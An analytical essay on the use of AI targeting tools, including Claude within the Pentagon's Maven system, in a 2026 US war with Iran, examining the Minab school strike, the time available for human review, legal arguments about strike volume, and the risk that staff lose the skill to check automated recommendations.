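The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The fullest official account of software's role in the war is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's AI chief gave to a House subcommittee in May. It credits the Maven Smart System and a data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Maven had more than 50,000 users by then. The statement does not mention Claude, the Anthropic model that was in Maven when the war began.

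Claude's part is known only from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources, and they differ on how large it was. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives Claude the smallest role. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, describes Maven and Claude as a pair. Air Force Times gives Claude the largest role.

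| Account | What the tool did | Closest role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Albergotti | Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven | Describe |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Maven, paired with Claude, suggested and prioritised targets and gave coordinates | Rank or recommend |
| Air Force Times | Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike | Rank, and draft the case for approval |

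The third version would affect reliance most, because a legal adviser who receives a finished justification has to look for faults in it instead of working out whether the strike is lawful. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's main worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using the model.

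Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 342 strikes would take 57 staff hours, or about five twelve-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage. Staff had also chosen many of the first targets well before the war. The published numbers therefore don't prove that officers approved strikes without reviewing them, but they don't rule it out either, since they leave out the recommendations that officers refused. A refusal rate would be better evidence of this than anything the Pentagon has released about the tool's speed.

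The military argues that these tools let it strike lawful targets faster while commanders still make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a three-star commander usually approves them, whether or not AI proposed them. Striking faster also reduces Iran's ability to strike back. Stanley adds that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video, exhausting work that software can share.

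This is a reasonable case for automating the search for targets, but it is weaker when applied to approval. If "days into seconds" covers the whole process, there isn't time for even a 20-second review. Cooper's remarks suggest that AI takes seconds to sift data and people then take as long as they need, but nobody has published how long they took. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

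### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school had once been part of the neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound.

As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation, according to O'Connor. Cooper told Congress in May that a US bomb may have caused the strike (Miami Herald) and that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026).

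Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises the only published official findings, which come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack, that it was indiscriminate and that it amounted to a war crime. The United States had failed to update the school's entry in its targeting databases or to confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission considered this reckless, which is worse than negligent, and found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. The Reuters report mentions no finding about AI.

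According to a New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated information. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Human Rights Watch alleged in March that the strike violated the laws of war.

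The reports disagree about AI.

- Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts who missed the changes in the images and public information about the school.
- Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. It considers Claude unlikely to be the primary cause.
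- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an analysis that blames old data combined with a highly accelerated software process. On this account Maven took over the wrong classification and nobody verified it.
- O'Connor, writing most recently, refers to media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The outdated entry is well supported, since the UN mission and the reported preliminary inquiry both point to it. It is not publicly known whether AI selected, ranked or merely displayed the target. The target may also have reached the final list without the use of a language model. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before the war.

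Time pressure is a plausible contributing cause. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because of the speed and scale of the operation. An internet search could have turned up the school, according to Albergotti, and a reviewer could do one in ten minutes. But the military had about a decade to correct the entry, so the speed of the campaign can't explain why it was still wrong when the campaign began.

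A headquarters short of reviewers might save time by giving ten minutes only to the targets that look risky. If 100 of 1,000 targets got ten minutes and the rest got 20 seconds, review would take about 22 hours instead of 167. That method would probably have failed at Minab, because a building listed as a factory on a naval base looks like a routine target and would have had the 20-second review.

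Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images and search far more documents than an analyst can. Military experts told him that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the target for such a comparison. A tool that compared the images for every target would not depend on someone noticing an anomaly first, and it would make the staff's review better as well as faster. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

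The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly) reports that Senator Kelly told Cooper he understood Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. With 1,000 targets on the first day, ten people working twelve-hour shifts would have about seven minutes per target, and one person would have 43 seconds. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the team was not necessarily responsible for checking every target.

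Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. According to Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University, Cooper testified to "one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions". The Miami Herald reports that the New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Damage to a school doesn't prove that a strike was unlawful, or that an American weapon caused it. But an army that investigates only one case can't learn from the others how often its target recommendations were wrong.

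### When every recommendation is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that a high volume of targets can do harm even if every recommendation is correct.

The argument starts from the law of war, which forbids some attacks and permits others but does not require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons, and often because they cannot find or hit everything the law would allow. A tool that removes this last limit brings an army's attacks closer to the maximum the law permits.

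Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,250 a year. Suppose each strike is expected to kill two civilians, and that this is proportionate to the military advantage each time. Expected civilian deaths rise from 200 a year to 36,500, although each strike is as lawful as before. A reviewer who checks each recommendation perfectly would not prevent this, because she judges one strike at a time.

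Shereshevsky and Shany discuss tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that use such systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define, and that defenders might respond by placing more forces among civilians.

He also presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open its main empirical question, whether an army without these tools would attack just as widely in an intense urban war between bitter enemies, up to the limit of what its staff could process. The war with Iran offers some evidence on both sides. Cooper reportedly told Washington by July that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, which suggests that they used the extra capacity once they had it. But O'Connor points out that American leaders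 made similar remarks in Afghanistan and during the Korean War, when they had no AI to speed up targeting.

A related problem, according to Feldstein, is that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. Targeting tools make this confusion easier because they count targets but don't measure whether hitting them brings the war closer to an end. A commander may be able to avoid it by deciding how many strikes a day serve her purpose before she sees how many the tool can supply.

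### Loss of skill

Staff who use a tool every day may become less able to check it. Hawley and colleagues name loss of skill and loss of awareness as the two main problems of supervising automation. In the older experiment with a simulated life-support system, the investigators found a small effect of this kind on skill when they took the aid away.

The newer evidence on language models mostly concerns how much effort people put into a task. Washington Technology describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people using these models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A paper from the Air Force's research laboratory warns that widespread use of language models can make people reason more alike. Morteza Dehghani, one of its authors, thinks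 experienced analysts may stop using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

Neither result shows that regular users have lost an ability. An officer who skips a check because the tool is usually right could still do the check if asked, but one who hasn't estimated a bridging time by hand for two years may not be able to. To tell the difference, an army would have to test the same officers without the tool, once before they start using it and again some months later. A former senior official who worked on deploying AI in combat told Washington Technology that AI is being deployed so quickly that safeguards for users' judgement may not be in place.

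The river-crossing calculation shows why a staff might not notice the loss. Suppose the selective officer's own accuracy falls from 70% to 60% over a year, while the aid is still right 85% of the time and she still tells its good advice from its bad as well as before.

| | Before | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the aid | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| Without the aid | 70% | 60% |

With the tool running, her results drop by only three points, which her superiors could easily attribute to harder problems. If she also lost the ability to tell good advice from bad, and followed the aid at random in 62.5% of disagreements, she would be right 75.6% of the time. Her review would then make the decisions worse than the aid's own, though she would still sign every order.
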